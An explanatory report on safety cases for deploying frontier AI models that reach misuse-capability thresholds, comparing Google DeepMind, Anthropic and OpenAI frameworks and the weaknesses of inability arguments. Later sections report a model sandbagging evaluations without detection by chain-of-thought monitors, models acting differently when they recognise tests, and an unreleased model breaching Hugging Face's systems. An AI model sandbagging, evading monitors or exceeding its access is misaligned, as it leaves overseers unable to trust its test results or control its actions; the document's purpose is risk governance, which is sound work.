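# Safety Cases for Deploying Frontier AI Models That Reach a Dangerous-Capability Threshold

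## What a safety case is and when a developer needs one

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) took up the idea around 2024, as they began to plan for models that might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A developer that wants to release such a model needs to explain why the release will not lead to that sort of harm, and a safety case lets other people check that explanation.

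The harm considered here is misuse, in which a person uses the model's help to do damage. Google DeepMind also plans safety cases for models that could speed up AI research or weaken human control, but those cases rest on partly different evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list what a developer needs: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. An invented example for a chatbot might run like this:

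- Claim: opening the model to anyone with an online account does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack.
  - Argument: a model raises that risk only if it helps novices, because experts can manage without it.
    - Sub-claim: the model gives novices no useful help.
      - Evidence: in a trial, novices with the model planned laboratory work no better than novices with a search engine.

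Laying out the reasoning this way lets a critic challenge the evidence and the argument separately. The trial may have been flawed, perhaps because the novices had little practice with chatbots. Even if the trial was sound and the sub-claim is true, the top-level claim may not follow, because a model that does nothing for novices might still save a trained biologist months of work.

Real cases have many more branches than the example above. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, which concerns cyber attacks, breaks one main claim into narrower and narrower sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also separates the objective, which is the level of safety the developer commits to showing, from the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The example above combines the two in its first line. In the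 paper's sketch of a safety case, the scope covers who can use the model, what monitoring is in place and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case. The paper does not suggest that this sketch would be good enough for a real system.

In a safety case, a developer explains why the steps it took and the test results it obtained, taken together, are enough to show that a system is safe enough. A checklist of steps or a report of test results can be complete and accurate while the system remains dangerous, because the steps may have been the wrong ones and the tests may have missed the danger. Buhl and colleagues distinguish claims about outcomes from claims such as "we followed the standard", which describes a product, and "we used the best available tests", which describes a process. Neither amounts to the claim that the system is safe enough. The developer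 also bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise.

According to Buhl and colleagues, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that something was safe by showing that its design followed the rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases, which require companies to do that examination, are now a recognised best practice in the United Kingdom, and the definition at the head of this section goes back to a 2007 Ministry of Defence document. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics have warned for years that a weak one can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

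AI developers start from a weaker position than nuclear operators. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim and how far to trust tests of a model's capabilities.

### Capability thresholds, inherent risk and residual risk

A developer usually writes a safety case when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own rules require extra safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in company-wide policies, often called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. A safety case covers only one model, while a framework covers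 all of a company's frontier models, but the developer also has to defend the framework in the safety case. If it argues that a model is safe because it falls below a threshold, it must also give reasons to believe that the threshold is in the right place.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. The misuse CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. The company describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. A model reaches the CBRN level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative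 AI.

This definition depends heavily on judgement. In February 2025 the equivalent threshold described something closer to a skill, namely significant help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase a low-resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. Since September 2025 the threshold has been based on additional expected harm, so the company must estimate harm before it can decide whether a model has reached it. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or experimental data, and used them mainly to rank scenarios and get a sense of scale.

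Risk assessments distinguish inherent risk, which a model poses without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. A model that could guide a beginner through growing a pathogen has a high inherent risk. The residual risk may be low if the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, uses a second model, called a classifier, to screen its answers for dangerous content, and bans users who keep asking.

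There are two main kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A safeguard argument is that the model has the capability but its safeguards keep the risk low. Buhl and colleagues count both as safety cases. Google DeepMind uses the term only for models that have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so in practice its misuse safety cases are safeguard arguments.

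### How Google DeepMind decides on a release

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets out a process for addressing misuse that begins by assessing inherent risk. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test the model against specific attack scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might add. If the model reaches no threshold, the misuse process ends.

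If a model does reach a dangerous-capability threshold, staff build safeguards aimed at that capability. These can include further safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, detecting and patching jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to answer what it should refuse), identity checks on users, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. Staff then try to find out how well the safeguards hold, using automated tests, red teaming (in which people play the attacker), and research on who might attack and how. The result is a residual risk assessment. Staff go back and forth between the safeguards and the assessment, using each to improve the other.

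For a model at a CCL, the company adds a safety case, which it defines as an "assessable argument" showing how it has reduced the severe risks linked to that CCL to an acceptable level. The company submits all of this to what the Framework calls "the appropriate governance function", which must find the residual risk acceptable, taking the safety case into account, before external deployment can go ahead. After release, the company monitors for incidents and may revise the assessment, the safety case or the safeguards. It submits material changes to the safety case to the same body.

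Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not identify the governance function. The earlier *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), archived in AGORA, gave examples of bodies, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, that would approve the company's plans once a model triggered an early warning. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the Centre for the Governance of AI criticizes the new governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

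The process covers only external deployments. To prevent misuse by its own employees, Google relies on background checks and access restrictions, which it considers sufficient for now. Separate security rules cover theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could remove the safeguards. A small release to trusted testers can skip the capability assessment if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

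### The five factors

For the residual risk assessment, Google DeepMind offers five factors:

1. The effectiveness of the safeguards. Tests might show that the model refuses so reliably, and resists jailbreaks so well, that attackers are unlikely to get through.
2. The likelihood and consequences of misuse, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the likelihood and consequences of someone circumventing, deactivating or subverting the safeguards.
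3. The scope of the deployment. A small private trial may carry much less risk than a public launch.
4. Other public models. If a rival's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, one more release is less likely to add much risk.
5. The record of related incidents. Frequent attempts at misuse call for stronger safeguards, and rare ones allow for weaker.

The second factor is the most demanding. Staff can measure how effective the safeguards are before release, but they cannot measure in the same way how many people will attempt misuse over the following year, or how much damage a successful attempt would do. Capability also increases after release as users discover better prompts and build tools around the model that its developer never tried. The safeguards themselves may also fail. The company does not define the three verbs it uses for this, but they seem to refer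 to different failures. A user circumvents a safeguard by finding a jailbreak. A safeguard is deactivated when a fault stops it or somebody switches it off. A subverted safeguard would keep running and appear to work, but would no longer prevent misuse.

A red-team result is evidence about only the first of these failures, and only for the methods the red team thought of. Suppose skilled testers need a hundred hours to find a working jailbreak. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, the next user may need only ten minutes. A safety case that reports only the hundred hours describes the risk on launch day, but most of the exposure comes later.

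The Framework does not require the company to consider any of these five factors. It says the assessment "could take into account factors such as" these, so a developer could leave out any of them and still comply. In Version 3.1, the glossary entry on safety cases and the summary of how the company decides whether to accept a risk both give shorter lists of considerations for misuse, which include the other four factors but omit the second. These lists are also only examples, and the omission may mean nothing, but it would be worth reviewers checking whether a safety case under this Framework includes the second factor.

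The fourth factor compares a model with those already public, whereas the company measures a CCL against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross the threshold by a wide margin and still count as adding little risk if a competitor has already released a similarly capable model with weak safeguards. This is reasonable as a statement about marginal risk, but it also means that two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as evidence that their own adds little risk.

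### From option to requirement to supplement

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has included safety cases since Version 1.0, published in May 2024, though their role has changed with each version. Version 1.0 presented four illustrative levels of deployment safeguards. Level 2, "Safety case with red team validation", used the safety case to set a robustness target meant to keep the number of incidents below an amount fixed in advance. The model could be released only after the safeguards had met that target.

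In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made this option the standard process for every misuse CCL. The company explained in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it thought all critical capabilities deserved the more thorough treatment. Version 2.0 replaced the target fixed in advance with a safety case that a corporate governance body had to find adequate. The company needed that approval only for general availability, meaning a public release without significant restrictions on users.

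Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which followed in September, extended the approval to external deployments in general. It also added the five factors, but introduced them with the word "could". Version 2.0 had mentioned only the likelihood and consequences of misuse, but had more firmly described the assessment as a safety case "taking into account" such factors. Version 3.0 also weakened the commitment to revise the case after release, from "will be updated" to "may be updated".

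Through version 3.0, the assessment and the safety case were the same document. In version 3.1, the residual risk assessment is the main document, and a separate safety case supplements it at a CCL. It is hard to tell how much this matters, since Google DeepMind lists nearly the same considerations for both and does not say what a safety case must add. Version 3.1 also created a new class of models that do not require a safety case. A practical explanation for the change is that the company needed a name for the assessment of these models, though one could also read it as a demotion of the safety case.

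These are models at a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". According to an April 2026 note in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), TCLs are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. A TCL is a threshold in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a model may soon reach a CCL. The only TCL for misuse is for CBRN. A model that reaches it goes through almost the whole process above, with safeguards, a residual risk assessment and approval before external release, but its developer does not have to write a safety case. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers Google's Gemini 4 Argon, has separate CBRN assessments for the CCL and the TCL.

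Whether a model with some ability to assist a chemical or biological attack needs a safety case depends on whether the harm would be severe or merely significant. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company has not explained the difference.

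## Stating the claim and the acceptable level of risk

The claim at the top of a safety case determines what evidence the developer has to gather. No test result could contradict "Model M is safe for public release", because the sentence leaves open who will use the model, which harms matter and how much harm would be too much. A testable version, with an invented figure for the risk limit, might be:

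> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, offering version 2.1 of Model M through the company's chat app to adults with verified accounts will add no more than 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks, compared with not offering it.

The developer calculates expected deaths by multiplying the deaths in each possible attack by the attack's probability and adding up the results. Ten expected deaths a year could mean a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

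Each detail in the claim rules something out. The version number matters because Google DeepMind, for example, treats later versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. Without it, a claim about "Model M" could still cover a later version that is much better at biology, even though Google DeepMind retests versions that have improved materially. Naming the chat app excludes services that let customers retrain the model, which could weaken its refusals. The end date means the developer must make the argument again after attackers have had six months to look for jailbreaks.

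The users named in the claim are the people who get access. Any further narrowing, to the kind of attacker the developer has studied, belongs in a sub-claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a top-level claim about a whole class of harm. One of its sub-claims is that the model can add to this harm only by helping novices along one pathway, where a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A critic who worries about trained biologists can challenge that sub-claim. If the top-level claim covered only attacks by novices, the argument could be sound without addressing trained biologists at all.

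### Absolute risk and added risk

Clymer and colleagues word their main claim in two ways. In one version the AI assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level", and in the other it "does not increase risks" above a threshold, T. They calculate the risk with the assistant deployed minus the risk without it, so the second wording fits better. Once other companies offer similar models, an assistant could satisfy the second claim but not the first, because much of the risk would exist without it.

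An absolute limit caps the risk that a model would pose by itself, regardless of what other models are available. A limit on added risk, which companies usually call marginal risk, caps how much a release increases the risk that already exists. Suppose that biological attacks would cause 20 expected deaths a year without generative AI, 45 if either of two similar models were public, and 47 if both were. The second model released adds only 2 deaths a year, since most people who would misuse it could already misuse the first. If it were the only one released, it would add 25. The second model would therefore meet a limit of 10 deaths a year on added risk but exceed the same limit on absolute risk.

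If a company uses its previous model as the baseline for each new one, every update may add very little risk while ten updates together add a lot. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem, but over time it becomes harder to estimate what attackers could have done without AI.

### Google DeepMind's tests and the provision on comparable models

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its thresholds, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to serious harm. A model that reaches a misuse threshold has to pass two tests:

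- Safeguards have reduced the residual risk of harm to "an acceptable level".
- Security around the model's weights reaches the level that the framework recommends, or the company judges it adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches the security of similar models. The company may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The framework does not give a number for "acceptable" risk. It says only that the "increase in likelihood of harm" from the release must be acceptable, which limits added risk but covers only its likelihood, although the company defines its misuse CCLs by expected harm. Read literally, this rule would allow a release that made attacks deadlier but no more likely. The company adds that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It also says its assessments will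 often be partly subjective, so two careful reviewers could apply this test to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

Under the first test's provision on comparable public models, a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. In the example above, a second developer that refused to release would prevent only 2 expected deaths a year, because attackers would use the other model, which may have weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind thinks safeguards in general will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues more broadly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

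Both developers in the example can truthfully report that their model adds 2 deaths, but together the models account for 27, a figure that appears in neither safety case. The first release added 25 deaths and should have failed. Once its developer went ahead anyway, the weakest safeguards on the market became the standard for everyone, because a second or third developer could pass without making its own model safer.

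If the rival's model is such a good substitute that attackers lose nothing when a developer holds back, legitimate users may not lose much either, so the benefits of release are smaller and the argument for it is somewhat weaker. The claim that attackers lose nothing also needs evidence, because a threshold marks only a minimum and one model above it can be far more capable than another. The rival's model may also be harder to use, or the rival may fix its safeguards a month later. A safety case that relies on this provision should therefore include tests of the rival's model and should lapse if the rival's safeguards improve.

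The arguments for and against the provision can both be right, because the first concerns what one company can achieve alone and the second concerns what happens when every company reasons the same way. A developer can at least report the absolute risk alongside the risk its model adds. Anthropic similarly commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind's framework attaches no such duties to the provision.

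### Turning "low" and "high" into a number

Safety frameworks mostly describe risk in words. Clymer and colleagues begin by translating words such as "medium" and "high" into quantities like expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer in their example then tries to show that a capable model with safeguards poses about as much risk as a less capable model without them.

A company can derive a limit on acceptable risk from the models it already releases. If it releases models just below its capability threshold without special safeguards, it has in effect accepted the risk they pose. It can estimate that risk, say at 10 expected deaths a year, and hold a more capable model with safeguards to the same figure. This limit will be wrong if the threshold is in the wrong place. It also reflects only what the company has been willing to accept, which may be more than anyone else would.

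A definition of severe harm cannot serve as a risk limit because it does not include a probability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. For an attack that would kill 5,000 people, a release that raises the annual probability by one percentage point adds 50 expected deaths a year, while one that raises it by a tenth of a point adds 5. The harm is equally severe in both cases, but only the second release is within a limit of 10 expected deaths a year.

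Developers know the most about their models, but they also profit from releasing them, and the people who would die in an attack have no say. That is a good reason for a public body to choose the risk limit and for the developer to estimate whether its model stays below it. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate, perhaps through national regulation, with standards bodies or auditors filling in for now. However, it does not propose that these third parties set a numerical limit. Until someone does, a developer can publish its own limit before it has test results, so that it cannot adjust the limit to fit them.

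If nobody sets a value for T, the maximum acceptable risk, a reviewer who estimates 30 expected deaths a year has no clear ground for rejecting the case, since the developer can reply that 30 is acceptable. The developer also needs this value to know when to act. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, it must respond to new attacks before the estimated risk exceeds T.

The limit on acceptable risk can be exact even when the estimated risk is a wide range, because the limit expresses how much risk people are prepared to tolerate. This answers the usual objection that estimates of misuse are too uncertain for numbers. A cautious developer would compare the top of the range with the limit. If the estimate runs from 1 to 1,000 expected deaths and the limit is below 1,000, the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable, and calling the risk "low" would hide this.

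### How Anthropic and OpenAI word acceptable risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contained something close to an absolute limit. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels", regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, for the reason given above about pausing alone. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

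For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the recommendation is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. It commits to keeping its present protections or better ones, and to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This test differs from a limit on risk, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk.

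Anthropic makes a stricter commitment for cases where it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This partly answers the worry about companies citing one another. However, "highly capable" means a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so the commitment would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

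Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development. The framework has a separate section on marginal risk.

| Company | Words for acceptable misuse risk | Size of the harm | Baseline for judging a model's capabilities |
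|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | "Severe", with no figures | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that attackers are not "significantly more likely" to succeed | For novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | For known biological and chemical threats, the tools of 2021 |

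OpenAI defines the size of the harm most precisely, but none of these phrases gives a probability. Anthropic has moved away from figures. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic risk, whereas the general definition in its current policy refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims about misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

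OpenAI's wording may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company promised to "evolve" the framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), described the plan as a rewrite.

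OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text seems to remain in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) mentions a framework for training practices that was still in preparation, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes how the company manages risk. The August announcement was mostly about monitoring, alignment and security during training, so even a thorough rewrite might leave "sufficiently minimize" unchanged.

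### When separate cases all pass

The drawback of a precise claim is that it leaves out everything beyond its scope. Suppose that society would accept 15 expected deaths a year from misuse of a certain model, and that the developer writes one safety case for biology and one for cyber attacks, each with a limit of 10. The biology team estimates 9 deaths and the cyber team 8, so both cases pass even though the total of 17 is more than society would accept. An attack that used both capabilities, such as disabling hospital computers during a deliberate outbreak, might be missing from both cases. Writing separate cases for several models can create the same problems.

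Someone has to combine the risks from separate threats into an overall assessment. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to include one, along with an assessment of each threat. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* asks for more detail on how the company will assess and communicate the overall risk from its models. At OpenAI, biology and cyber risk have separate owners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that the leaders for each area all report to its head of safety. That person would then be able to see both cases, but this does not ensure that anyone combines them.

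A developer can avoid the problem by starting with a total limit and dividing it among the risks. If it allotted 10 of the 15 deaths to biology and 5 to cyber attacks, the cyber case in the example would fail, and the team would have to strengthen its safeguards. Dividing the total requires a common unit. Cyber attacks often cause financial losses, so the developer would have to decide how many dollars count as much as a death. Or it can set separate limits for deaths and financial losses, and count the harm from every case against both.

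## Arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability

The simplest safety argument is an inability argument, because it needs no evidence about safeguards. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched one as a list of capability "red lines" with evidence that the model crosses none of them. The next month, Arthur Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute published *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. It was the first to set out an inability argument in detail, from the top-level claim down to individual test scores, and it did so for cyber attacks.

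At that time, developers relied largely on inability arguments, often without stating them explicitly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped using these arguments for several kinds of misuse.

### The steps of the cyber template

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and connects it to test results in five steps:

1. List the risk models. A risk model combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare, looks for security flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
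2. Derive the capability that each risk model needs. Here, the AI model would have to raise the data analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
3. Choose proxy tasks, which are concrete tests whose results should track the real capability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. The developer sets a pass mark by estimating or measuring how people at each level would score.
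4. Run the tasks. The model can work alone, work with some help from an evaluator, or assist human participants.
5. Infer from scores below the pass mark that the model could not give the data analyst this help in a real attack.

The developer does not have to test every kind of attacker. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the risk models that involve the easiest attacks, reasoning that an AI model that cannot enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a sophisticated one.

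These steps cover only conventional attacks, which use known techniques. Developers can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so they have to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly, which is impossible if they have published its weights. This part of the template does not argue that the model lacks the capability. Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, to it: the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

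Goemans and colleagues also did not put a number on the top-level claim, because they thought tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. A developer that has set a limit in expected deaths therefore also needs to estimate the risk from a model that scores just below the pass mark.

### How each inference can fail

The list of risk models has to include every serious route to harm. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national cybersecurity agencies. Their template measures whether a model makes an attacker more skilled, so a model could pass even if it let a competent criminal run a thousand attacks at once with no gain in skill. Goemans and colleagues left this problem to later research, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own. Autonomy has since become central. OpenAI's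 Critical cyber threshold describes a model that can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

The argument also requires that a model that fails the proxy tasks would fail in a real attack. Proxy tasks can be easier than a real attack, because a model that fails them should fail in the attack too. Tasks that are harder than a real attack, or different from one, are less reliable evidence. A model might fail at clever puzzles and still help someone break into a water company that has not updated its software for years. Developers under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks on which their model does badly, so the template calls for outside checks on the choice. Trials with human participants can understate how much the model helps, because volunteers may give up sooner than someone who wants to cause damage.

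The scores have to reflect the best performance that the attacker in the risk model could get from the AI model. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that performance. A modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a beginner. For a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work through long tasks, train it further on relevant examples, and continue until extra rounds barely improve the scores.

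Evaluators also have to keep refusals from lowering the model's score. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had access to a variant of OpenAI's model with no biological safeguards. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, whereas attackers can experiment for as long as the model is on the market. Some attackers will also have better material than any evaluator, such as a state's private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the capability threshold low enough to allow for what attackers could gain from more time and better material.

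Too little computing time can produce the same error. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has about an 8% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there might wrongly conclude that it cannot do the task. An attacker who could pay for 100 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in cyber attacks, because the attacker can often tell at once which attempt worked, while someone trying to grow a pathogen cannot.

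The model also has to perform at full strength during the test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", as hypothetical. They thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and considered it less relevant to misuse than to other risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can sandbag without being caught by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found this by pushing the model to evade the monitors, so the result does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Even so, innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence that a low score is genuine. Sandbagging matters for misuse too, because a developer misled by a low score might release the model without safeguards, and users might then get help that the model withheld during testing.

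Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low scores even harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits examine behaviour, so the percentages do not measure how many capability scores are too low. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer making an inability argument could run the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests, and compare the scores.

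The template mainly checks for sandbagging by training the model further on examples of successful work, which should bring out a skill that the model has but does not show. This can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model or if the training does not carry over to new tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of CBRN weapons, a sign that work on the subject has advanced considerably since 2024.

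Weak elicitation, short tests and sandbagging all lower scores, so a low score is evidence of inability only if the developer can rule out all three. A high score is good evidence of capability unless the answers leaked into the training data. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. A developer that was 90% confident in each of five independent assumptions (about the risk models, the tasks, the elicitation, the computing time and the model's effort) would be only 59% confident that all five held.

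### When the developer cannot rule the capability out

Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60 on some set of tasks, and a model scores 40. If the developer has good evidence that better prompts, tools and training would add at most 10 points, it has shown that the model is below the threshold. If they might add 30, the developer cannot make an inability argument, although it has not shown that the model is dangerous.

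Anthropic reached this position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes the company as saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for the level of protection meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic applied those protections as a precaution, and later explained that because of better test results it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help.

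Epoch AI, a research group, examined eight AI developers' biological tests and found that the most common ones, publicly described benchmarks, soon stop being informative because models reach the top scores. SecureBio reports that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52% on VCT, a virology test of laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and beat every human expert who had taken it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Developers can now hardly cite VCT as evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. But the score does not prove that the model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, because answering questions about a method is easier than carrying it out.

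A developer that is unsure whether its model has the dangerous capability should move to a safeguard argument, because the burden of proof is on the developer and its doubts count against release. A sound safeguard argument works whether or not the model has the capability, because safeguards that keep the risk low for a model with it will also keep the risk low for a model without it. Unnecessary safeguards do restrict legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, queries on some topics went to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those sessions were harmless. This drawback is real but small compared with the risk of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

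OpenAI acted on a similar doubt when it still thought only that Astra "might reach" the Critical cyber threshold. It tightened security and monitoring for internal use and paused work that did not comply.

A developer that acts on doubt about a model's capability may stop trying to resolve that doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI said that it was "treating" its three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cyber and in biology and chemistry, which does not show how capable it thought they were. A developer still needs to know how capable its model is, because the remaining risk depends on what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

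### Where developers still argue inability in 2026

Developers have largely stopped arguing that their leading models cannot help with known kinds of attack. They now mostly make inability arguments about higher thresholds, claiming that the models lack more dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Harm | Threshold reached, or treated as reached | Threshold that the developer's assessment puts out of reach |
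|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Cyber attacks | High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Cyber attacks | Critical | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber attacks | Alert threshold | CCL |

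OpenAI can no longer argue that all its models fall below its highest threshold for cyber attacks. Less than two months after GPT-5.6, Astra became the first model it rated Critical. The argument also fails for cheaper models at lower thresholds, since OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the least expensive. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's cyber capabilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone.

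Google still argued that Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capability. Its model card, in an extract published by ConductAtlas, reports that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL). Google kept its mitigations in place, so it did not rely on this argument alone. The threshold for dangerous cyber capability is also difficult to define. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders patch old ones, and that a capability considered advanced today may later become routine defensive practice.

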